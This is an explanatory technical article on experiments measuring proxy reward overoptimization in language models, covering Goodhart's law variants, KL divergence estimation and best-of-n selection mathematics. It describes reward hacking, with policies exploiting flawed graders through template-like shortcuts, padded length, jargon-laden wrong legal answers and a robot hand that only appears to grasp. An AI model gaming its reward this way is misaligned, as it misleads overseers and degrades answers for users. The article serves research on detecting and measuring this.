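# Measuring optimization strength and the true objective in experiments on proxy overoptimization

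## What an overoptimization experiment is and what it measures

Proxy overoptimization is a loss of quality that begins while the score being optimized is still rising. Language model developers run into it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so they train their models against a proxy score instead. Optimizing the proxy hard enough can lower quality. Researchers study this effect in controlled experiments that track both the score and quality.

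Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ran an overoptimization experiment in which they trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. A cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, graded every answer against a checklist, and training pushed that grade up. Every 20 steps, the cheap grader and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both grades rose at first. The stronger grader's grade peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap grader's grade kept rising, to 72%.

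An experiment needs four parts to produce a curve like this. The first is the initial policy, which is the model that responds to prompts, as it was before training (here, Qwen3-8B). The second is the proxy reward, the score being optimized (here, the cheap grader's score). The third is an optimizer, which trains the policy to increase the proxy reward. Yang and colleagues used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The fourth is a stand-in for the true objective. Researchers call its score the gold reward, and the optimizer never uses it.

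Plotting the curve requires measuring how strongly the policy has been optimized and how good its responses are. Yang and colleagues measured optimization strength in training steps and quality with the stronger grader. In a post on the mathematics of optimizing a proxy, OpenAI measures quality by the average true reward and optimization strength by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of responses has moved from the initial policy's. The choice of either measure is debatable, and different choices can produce different curves for the same run.

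### From comparisons to a score, and from a score to a policy

A checklist grade is one kind of proxy. The more common kind in this literature is a reward model, a language model with an added output that gives each response a single number. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used one to train a policy to summarize Reddit posts. They showed people two summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict these choices, then trained the policy to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. The steps can be repeated with new comparisons of the improved policy's summaries.

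The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects choices to scores. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a judge prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, that a judge would pick A. Training compares such predictions with people's actual choices on tens of thousands of pairs. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.31 and the update slightly widens the difference between the scores. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.31 and the update pushes the scores the other way almost three times as strongly.

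The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the study on which most later work is modeled, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shift every reward model so that the initial policy's responses average 0. They also scale the gold scores to a variance of 1 and rescale the proxy's scores so that the probabilities they imply fit the gold model's confidence. These adjustments give the scores a shared zero and unit, without which the gap between proxy and gold scores would be meaningless.

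The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The policy does not change, so every response is one the initial policy could have given. A larger n means stronger selection. OpenAI reports that in WebGPT, its question-answering model that browses the web, best-of-64 outperformed a policy trained by reinforcement learning, though it used more computation per answer. The model also visits many more websites in 64 attempts than in one, which may account for part of the advantage.

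Reinforcement learning changes the policy, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the reward model scores the finished text. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward to expect. PPO makes the response's tokens more probable where the reward beats this estimate and less probable where it falls short. It also clips each update to limit how far one round can move the policy. Each round samples from the updated policy, so over many rounds the policy can arrive at responses that it would almost never have written at the start.

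Most training set-ups penalize the policy for moving away from where it started. Stiennon and colleagues subtract β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward of a response y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities of y under the current and initial policies, and β is a coefficient that the researcher picks. If a response has become 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.05 its reward falls by 0.15. The average of this logarithm over the current policy's responses is the KL divergence of the current policy from the initial one. Gao and colleagues set β to zero in nearly all their runs.

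### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone leans on it for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant argued in a 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the law covers at least four different mechanisms, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave each a simple model. The post illustrates all four with height and basketball skill. Height is the proxy and skill the goal, except in the causal example, where the roles are reversed:

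- Regressional: selecting on the proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. Height helps, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, who stands 6′3″.
- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did in the ordinary range. The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does nothing to the other. Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because basketball players are tall.
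- Adversarial: other people learn which proxy is in use and game it. Hopeful players lie about their height.

Gao and colleagues apply the scheme to reward models. In an example of the extremal kind, longer answers were always better in the comparisons that trained the reward model, so it may reward length without limit, and an optimizer will reach lengths where the extra words no longer help. In an example of the causal kind, length went along with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so padding an answer raises its score but not its quality. Gao and colleagues did not expect the adversarial kind from the GPT-3-era models they used, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of it.

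*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, does not count the regressional kind as an instance of Goodhart's law. It treats this kind as the irreducible error of any imperfect measure and reserves the law's name for cases where something goes unexpectedly wrong. This view has some merit, because regressional error alone gives a curve shaped quite differently from the one Yang and colleagues saw.

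### A growing gap, a peak, and a fall below the start

Gao and colleagues work out the regressional case, in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are both normally distributed. Each extra unit of proxy reward then adds, on average, Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) units of gold reward. If the two variances are equal, this is one half, so a response 2 points above average in proxy reward is on average 1 point above average in gold reward, and a response 6 points above is on average 3 points above. The gap between proxy and gold reward grows from 1 to 3 while gold reward keeps rising.

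So a growing gap and a falling gold reward are separate findings. Three claims are in circulation, and writers often slide from one to another:

1. The gap between proxy reward and gold reward grows as optimization proceeds.
2. Gold reward reaches a peak and then declines.
3. Gold reward ends below its starting value, so that the initial policy was better than the optimized one.

After gold reward peaks, the gap between it and the proxy grows, because the proxy keeps rising while gold reward falls. The gap can also grow without a peak, and gold reward can peak without ever falling below its starting level.

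Each claim also calls for a different response from a developer. If the gap grows but nothing worse happens, *Goodhart Taxonomy* notes, the option with the highest proxy value is still the best choice, though its true value should be expected to fall short of its score. A peak in the true objective means there is a right point to stop optimizing. If the true objective falls below its starting value, the optimization did harm overall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses "overoptimization" only for the regime in which raising proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. That strict sense is the useful one, and a widening gap alone doesn't meet it.

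Surveys often describe overoptimization more loosely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing that the gap between proxy and true reward grows with optimization strength, and adds that too much training on a flawed score will eventually reduce quality. The noise-only case is a counterexample to the second claim. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an even simpler one, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so best-of-n under it cannot cause a decline. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who analyzed best-of-n and similar methods and found that true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline immediately, or decline and then improve.

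A small example with three possible responses produces a peak and then a fall below the start. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) supposes that a policy gives the first response 49% of the time, the second 49% and the third 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. On ordinary samples the proxy looks sound, because it ranks the two common responses correctly and the third hardly ever turns up. The original example goes no further than noting that optimization favours the third response. Working best-of-n through its numbers gives a full curve:

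| n | Average proxy reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 32 | 0.630 | 0.662 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Up to n = 4, selection mostly removes the second response, and quality improves. After that, the rare bad response appears among the candidates increasingly often and is selected whenever it does. From n = 19 on, the user would have been better off with a single unselected answer. Proxy reward rises throughout, so it doesn't show when quality starts to fall.

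Real experiments differ in which of the claims they support. Yang and colleagues show a growing gap and a peak. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points on their medical questions, and in a second run, on science questions, the gold mark fell 21.5 points from its peak to about 46% at step 600. A fall from the peak is a weaker result than a fall below the start. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the stronger result for a model trained with GRPO to answer legal questions. On 320 held-out questions, the trained model's accuracy was 0.43 lower than the untrained model's, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The proxy reward rose during training, and the answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.333 at step 45 of 476, so this run may have had no early phase in which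 training helped.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimizing the proxy stops improving the true objective, and strong when it makes the true objective worse. The paper finds that which of the two occurs depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors.

### Why experiments build a substitute for the true objective

Developers train on a proxy because the true objective is usually expensive to measure. Someone has to check carefully whether an answer is helpful or a claim is accurate, and the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected for training took thousands of hours of paid work. An overoptimization experiment needs even more labels. Gao and colleagues explain that it takes many labels to estimate a preference probability accurately, that the differences being measured are small, and that fitting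 a curve requires measurements at many points. Even a second model can be too expensive to use at every step. The stronger grader in the medical experiment costs about 20 times as much as the cheap one, so Yang and colleagues used it only every 20 steps.

Researchers use a stand-in for the true objective. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, larger than any of their proxies. It labelled the comparisons used to train the proxies and later scored the optimized policies. Other researchers collect human ratings at a few levels of optimization, prompt a language model to rate outputs in place of humans, or choose tasks whose answers a program can check.

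Because a 6-billion-parameter model stands in for people in Gao and colleagues' experiment, gold reward reflects how badly the proxy imitates that model but not how far the model is from what people want. They call this the main limitation of their work. They give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. Human raters would have approved of it too, so replacing the gold model with people would not solve this problem.

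Yang and colleagues respond by drawing no conclusions from the size of the gap. They argue that a grader with a constant bias shifts its whole curve up or down but cannot make one curve fall while the other rises, so the divergence is evidence even if neither grader is right. They concede that this argument does not cover a grader whose errors change as the policy changes. They therefore also check which criteria the weaker grader wrongly marks as met and how the answers change late in training, and both checks point to template-like shortcuts in the policy. This makes a drifting gold grader a less likely explanation of their curve, though a policy that has moved far from ordinary text could still be producing answers that neither grader marks reliably.

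## KL divergence from the initial policy

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of an optimized policy π from its initial policy π₀ is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible response y. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. A response that has become more likely adds to the sum and one that has become less likely subtracts from it. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical.

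In the three-response example from the previous section, the initial policy gives the responses 49%, 49% and 2% of the time, and best-of-4 changes these shares to 86.5%, 5.8% and 7.8%. The three terms of the KL divergence are 0.49, −0.12 and 0.11, so best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.47 nats from the initial policy.

### Estimating KL from samples

A language model can write infinitely many responses, so researchers estimate the sum from samples. They draw a response from the optimized policy, run it through both models, and record the probability that each model gives to each token. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log ratio for the response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, including the token that ends it. Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 under the optimized policy and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 under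 the initial one. The log ratios are 1.39, 0 and −0.69, which add up to 0.69, so the response has become twice as likely. Averaging this sum over many responses, and then over many prompts, gives the estimate.

The average is correct in the long run but noisy, and a small sample can give a negative number. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, measured the noise on a GPT-2 model they trained to write positive film reviews. They drew 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts and compared several estimators. The plain average gave a KL divergence of 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 with one response per prompt and 0.05 with ten.

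Many training libraries use a different estimator, which John Schulman proposed in 2020. It adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each response's log ratio. The added term averages zero and makes every response's estimate nonnegative. The estimator did badly in the GPT-2 test, giving 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The error comes from responses that the initial policy often wrote and the optimized policy almost never does, such as negative reviews. If the initial policy was 1,000 times as likely to write a response, that response contributes −6.9 + 999, or about 992 nats, when sampled. With one response per prompt, a researcher using this estimator could easily place a checkpoint two or three nats from its true position on the axis.

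Amini and colleagues propose an improvement that takes little extra compute. At each position, the two models give complete probability distributions over the next token, so the KL divergence between them can be computed exactly. Their estimator adds up these exact values along the sampled response, instead of using only the two models' probabilities for each sampled token. The standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.11 with one response per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten, and the estimate can't be negative.

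The choice of estimator also affects training when the KL divergence is part of the training objective. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that some common ways of including the estimate in the objective give biased gradients and can make training unstable, while unbiased versions performed better on both the training task and other tasks. Two runs with the same nominal penalty can therefore train differently.

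### What changes if the direction is reversed

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π ‖ π₀) averages over the optimized policy's responses, so it is large when the optimized policy often gives responses that the initial policy rarely gave. The reverse, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the initial policy's responses and is large when the optimized policy has stopped giving responses that used to be common.

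The two directions of KL divergence can differ greatly. In the three-response example, best-of-100 raises the probability of the third response from 2% to 87% and lowers that of the second from 49% to about 1 in 10³¹. KL(π ‖ π₀) is 3.1 nats, while KL(π₀ ‖ π) is 35 nats. Nearly all of the 35 nats come from the second response, which the initial policy produces about half the time and the new policy almost never produces.

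Overoptimization experiments normally report KL(π ‖ π₀), the same quantity used in the reinforcement learning penalty. A policy that has lost most of its variety can therefore have a modest KL divergence. If it always gives one answer that the initial policy gave 5% of the time, KL(π ‖ π₀) is only 3.0 nats, while the reverse divergence, KL(π₀ ‖ π), is infinite.

Papers name the two directions inconsistently. Shah and colleagues call KL(π ‖ π₀) the reverse KL, while *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) calls it the forward KL, so a reader has to check the formula. For either direction, the samples should come from the model written first in the formula. *Features as Rewards* (2026) does this, computing the KL from the base model on the base model's completions and the KL from the trained policy on the policy's completions.

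### A nat as a unit of selection

Suppose a policy only discards some of the initial policy's responses, and the ones it keeps had total probability p under the initial policy. Each kept response becomes 1/p times as likely. The logarithm of that ratio is −ln p for every kept response, so its average, the KL divergence, is also −ln p. OpenAI uses this case to explain what a KL figure means. Keeping the best half of the responses gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, keeping the best tenth gives 2.3, and keeping the best hundredth gives 4.6. One nat corresponds to keeping 37%.

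OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats from the initial policy before the true objective began to fall. Filtering the initial policy's responses to keep only one in 22,000 would produce about the same divergence. Reinforcement learning doesn't select responses this way, so the comparison only conveys size.

The KL divergence depends on what fraction of the initial policy's responses the new policy discards, regardless of why. Keeping the tenth with the highest reward gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, and so does keeping a tenth chosen by whether the second word begins with a vowel.

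### Why researchers plot reward against the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues plot their scaling laws against d = √KL rather than KL divergence itself. The reason is easiest to see when reward under the initial policy is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s.

Suppose that optimization shifts this distribution up by x without changing its width. For a response with reward r, the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities is

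(r² − (r − x)²) / (2s²) = (2rx − x²) / (2s²)

The average reward under the optimized policy is x, so the average of this expression is (2x² − x²)/(2s²). The cost of the shift is

KL = x² / (2s²)

A KL of K nats gives a gain in reward of s√(2K), so doubling the gain takes four times as many nats. If s is 1, two nats give a gain of 2 and eight nats give a gain of 4. The gain is a straight line when plotted against √KL, but it flattens out when plotted against KL, even though the reward has no fault.

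No other policy can do better with the same budget. For any policy and any positive number t, a standard inequality gives

t · (average reward under π) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + ln(average of e^(t·r) under π₀)

For a normally distributed reward, the last term is t²s²/2. Dividing by t gives an upper bound of K/t + ts²/2 on the average reward. The bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K). The policy that reaches this bound is the exponential tilting of the initial policy, which multiplies each response's probability by the exponential of t times its reward.

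Keeping only the highest-reward responses raises reward by close to the maximum possible for the same KL divergence. The table compares the two for a normally distributed reward, with gains in standard deviations and KL divergence in nats.

| Share of responses kept | KL (nats) | Average gain | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 1.75 | 2.15 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 3.03 |
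| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10.00 | 4.14 | 4.47 |

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that the ceiling holds whenever the reward is sub-Gaussian under the initial policy, meaning that very high and very low scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. He concludes that a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Only a reward with fatter tails raises the ceiling, in one case by adding a term proportional to KL. The same bound applies to decreases, so a reward can fall by at most s√(2K).

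The same kind of limit applies to gold reward, with its own standard deviation in place of the proxy's. After 2 nats, gold reward can have risen or fallen by at most two standard deviations. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) likewise finds that the improvement in true reward from a smoothed version of best-of-n is at most on the order of √KL. The square-root law therefore limits how steeply gold reward can decline, but does not predict that it will decline.

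A second argument for the square root doesn't need a normal distribution. KL is at its minimum of zero when the policies are identical, and a curve is flat at its minimum, so when training changes a policy slightly, KL grows with the square of the change. Nobody optimized the initial policy for reward, so reward generally isn't flat there and grows in proportion to the change. Reward should then rise in proportion to √KL while the change stays small.

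Experiments roughly fit this picture. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grew almost linearly in √KL under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. But the curves bent at low KL, and straight lines fitted to the scores poorly predicted scores at higher KL. The researchers found no satisfactory formula for proxy reward and reported formulas for gold reward instead.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the ceiling with an exact expression. Consider the policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, which is again an exponential tilting. For each response the logarithm of the probability ratio is r/λ minus a constant. Averaging it over the optimized policy gives KL(π ‖ π₀), and averaging its negative over the initial policy gives KL(π₀ ‖ π). When the two are added, the constant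 cancels, leaving

gain in average reward = λ · ( KL(π ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π) )

They present this as disproving the square-root law. That is right if the law is supposed to hold for every reward distribution. For a normally distributed reward, though, both KL divergences are x²/(2s²) and λ is s²/x, so the expression equals x, the same gain as before. The square-root law is a special case of the exact result, and its accuracy as an approximation depends on the shape of the reward distribution.

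Monteiro Paes and colleagues make the exact result practical by rewriting both the gain and the KL divergence as averages over the initial policy's responses, so a researcher can draw the best attainable curve before training anything. Their estimates usually converged with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt. In the region where overoptimization matters most, when λ is small and the policy moves far, the estimates converged more slowly because a few high-reward responses dominate the average.

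### How response length inflates KL

The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) states this formula for reinforcement learning. The total therefore equals the average per-token KL times the average length. If the optimized policy differs from the initial one by 0.05 nats per token, the total is 10 nats for 200-token responses and 20 nats for 400-token responses.

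A policy can therefore appear to have undergone much more optimization simply because its answers are longer. Suppose a policy already differs from the initial policy by 0.05 nats per token and then learns to stop later, with its chance of ending at each token falling from 1 in 200 to 1 in 400. The change in stopping adds only about 0.3 nats to the KL divergence, but the average of 200 additional tokens adds another 10, even though the policy chooses its words the same way as before. In other experiments with the same set-up, Gao and colleagues did see optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

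Dividing the total KL by the response length doesn't solve the problem, because differences between policies are not spread evenly over a response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* compared, on 500 mathematics problems, models before and after reinforcement learning. It sampled two responses per problem, computed the KL divergence at each position up to 4,096 tokens, and found that the divergence was largest at the start and fell sharply afterwards. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), which argues that the signal in preference data is mostly in the early part of a response, also measures KL token by token. If two policies differ by 3 nats at the start of a response and agree after that, the total is 3 nats at any length, but the per-token average is 0.015 over 200 tokens and 0.0015 over 2,000. Here the total is the better measure, because the average makes the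 longer response look less optimized.

A KL bound is also less informative for longer responses. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that the average similarity between two responses to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, differs between two models by at most the square root of the whole-response KL. Since the difference can never exceed 1, the bound is useful only below one nat, and the paper calls it usually vacuous. At 0.05 nats per token, the whole-response KL reaches one nat after 20 tokens.

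### Equal KL, unequal optimization

One of Gao and colleagues' two objections to KL divergence as a measure of optimization is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, which increases KL without changing proxy or gold reward. If a policy that began 5% of its answers with "Certainly" now begins all of them that way, that change alone adds 3.0 nats of KL, and a reward model that ignores the opening word will score the answers the same as before. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO reached far less than the best attainable reward at every KL they tested, so much of the KL in those runs increased reward less than it could have.

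The opposite objection is that a policy can behave very differently in the cases that matter even when the KL divergence is very small. This can easily happen when the divergence is averaged over prompts. Suppose that on one prompt in 1,000 a policy always gives a particular harmful answer, to which the initial policy gave a probability of e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. The KL divergence on that prompt is 20 nats, but it adds only 0.02 nats to the average over all prompts, which is too little to notice on a plot that runs to 10 nats.

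A few tokens can also matter more than the rest of the response. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* found that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards particular opening tokens, and that it added little accuracy beyond what a Qwen3-14B base model reached when given such an opening. So the KL divergence in the opening tokens can correspond to most of the improvement in one run and none in another, as when a policy learns to open with "Certainly".

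Researchers can also examine which tokens the KL comes from. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) analyses a mixture of a model before and after reinforcement learning. The mixture samples from one model by default and switches to the other wherever their next-token distributions differ by more than a threshold. Its KL from the second model is at most the threshold times the expected number of tokens sampled from the first. With a threshold of 0.001 and an expected 1,000 such tokens, the KL is at most one nat. *Features as Rewards* reports KL separately for tokens in factual claims that the evidence supports and tokens in claims that it doesn't. This comes closer to measuring change that matters, but it requires knowing in advance which tokens matter.

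Gao and colleagues keep KL as their main axis despite both objections, because they find that it gives clean trends within a single optimization method. They have good evidence for this. They chose their best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it predicted the gold reward in a new experiment that went up to about 10 nats. The coefficients of their formulas changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same reward model, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL. They warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same effect.

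The defence works if the irrelevant part of the KL grows in proportion to the relevant part, which is plausible when only the size of the reward model or the policy varies. It is weaker when two runs of the same algorithm produce answers of different lengths. A reward model that scores long answers higher can then make gold reward peak at a larger KL without being any more robust. Detecting this requires recording response length alongside the KL.

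## The number of samples in best-of-n selection

Researchers have to use samples to estimate a trained policy's KL divergence, but they can usually calculate it for best-of-n from n alone, whatever the prompt, policy or reward model. OpenAI calls best-of-n well suited to experiments on Goodhart's law, partly because its mathematics is simple.

### From n to nats

A response's rank u is the share of the initial policy's responses that score below it on the proxy. A single draw from the initial policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1.

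The winner of n draws has a rank below u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density of the winning rank, n·u^(n−1). A single draw has density 1 at every rank, so best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response with rank u by n·u^(n−1). With n = 4, the top response becomes 4 times as likely and the median response half as likely. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) write the best-of-n policy as the initial policy multiplied by a factor that depends only on rank.

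The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winning responses:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) · (average of ln u)

For a winner, u^n is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of such a number averages −1. So ln u averages −1/n, and

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The table also lists three other quantities. The gain is the average rise in proxy reward, in standard deviations, assuming the proxy reward is normally distributed. The ceiling is the limit from the previous section, √(2·KL). The win rate is how often the selected response scores higher on the proxy than one new draw from the initial policy.

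| n | KL (nats) | Gain | Ceiling | Win rate on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 99.998% |

Best-of-n gets 91% to 95% of the largest gain possible for its KL divergence. The win rate is a poor measure of optimization strength because it is almost 100% by n = 64, while the proxy reward is still rising.

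For large n, the KL divergence is about one nat less than ln n. A selection rule that always kept a response from the top 1/n would have a KL divergence of exactly ln n, but the best of n draws comes from the top 1/n only about 63% of the time.

### Repeated responses and tied scores

The derivation assumes that no two draws are the same or get the same score. OpenAI therefore gives the formula for distributions without point masses, in which no single response has a positive probability. Language models don't meet this condition, because every response they can write has a positive probability. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound.

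They also give the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given response. If no two different responses have the same score, this probability is F^n − (F⁻)^n, where F is the probability that a draw from the initial policy scores no higher than the response, and F⁻ is the probability that it scores strictly lower.

The three-response example from the first section shows how far off the formula can be. Its highest-scoring response has a probability of 2%, so selection can make it at most 50 times as likely, and the KL divergence can't exceed ln 50, or 3.9 nats.

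| n | Exact KL (nats) | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.01 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.10 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 3.91 | 10.00 |

The error is negligible for long, varied answers. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If the most likely answer has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, δ is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, and the error at n = 60,000 is less than a billionth of a nat.

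The formula's overestimate becomes large when n times the probability of the highest-scoring response is well above 1. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on a few instructions. For "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly too high at about n = 20.

The true KL can also stall and then start rising again. In one constructed example, there are five possible responses. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The KL soon reaches about 1.4 nats and stays near there until n is in the hundreds. It then climbs towards 9.2 nats as the best response starts to appear among the samples.

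Ties have a similar effect. Suppose the proxy only passes or fails a response, 10% of the initial policy's responses pass, and ties are broken at random. However large n is, best-of-n can do no more than always return a passing response, so its KL divergence from the initial policy never exceeds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

These errors can look like a plateau on a plot of gold reward against the formula's KL. Once the policy has stopped changing, gold reward stays level while the formula's KL keeps rising with n. If half the prompts in an experiment have two equally likely answers and the other half have long answers, the average KL at n = 1,000 is 3.3 nats, but the formula gives 5.9. Beirami and colleagues point out that the formula also makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is, because it overstates the KL used to get each gain.

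A better estimate uses ε, the probability that the initial policy gives to the selected response, which a researcher can compute from the model. The simplest version is ln((1 − (1 − ε)^n)/ε). With ε = 0.02 and n = 1,000, it gives 3.9 nats, as in the table. When ε is tiny, it gives ln n, which is about one nat too high, and Beirami and colleagues propose a longer expression that removes this excess. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the average of the longer expression is never below the true KL. The conjecture held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

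### One pool of samples for every n

To plot gold reward against n, a researcher could run best-of-n many times for each n and average the gold rewards of the selected responses. This wastes most of the samples, since each run uses n responses to produce one measurement and the responses drawn for one n aren't reused for other values of n.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, avoid the waste by drawing one pool of N responses and averaging the result of best-of-n over every possible subset of size n. Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool by proxy reward, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. The response in place i wins a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its share of the subsets is therefore

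C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate for each n is the average gold reward weighted by these shares.

Suppose a pool contains four responses with gold rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, listed from lowest to highest proxy reward. For n = 2, there are six possible pairs. Best-of-n selects the first response in none of them, the second in one, the third in two and the fourth in three.

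| n | Shares of the four responses | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.583 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.400 |

Four samples are enough to estimate a curve from n = 1 to n = 4, which can include a peak and a fall below the starting value. The estimator is unbiased for every n up to N, the number of samples, and Gao and colleagues used it for all their best-of-n curves.

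The best-of-n estimate becomes less precise as n approaches N, the number of responses sampled per prompt. At n = N there is only one subset, so the estimate for each prompt uses the gold reward of a single response. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts and evaluated best-of-n up to n = 8,192, so the last point on their curve averages 128 gold scores. At n = 64, each pool splits into 128 separate groups, so the estimate uses far more information. The curve is therefore noisiest where optimization is strongest, which is also where a decline in gold reward would be most likely to show.

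*WebGPT* used the estimator to predict which answers people would prefer. To reduce the effect of overoptimization, Nakano and colleagues selected answers with one reward model and scored them with another, trained on separate data. The predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. The researchers expected the second model to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because selection would eventually favor answers that this model also overrated.

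### Why large n is expensive

Each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because of the computation required. Generating 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, and scoring them with the proxy and gold reward models, took about 700 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU, or about a fifth of a second per response.

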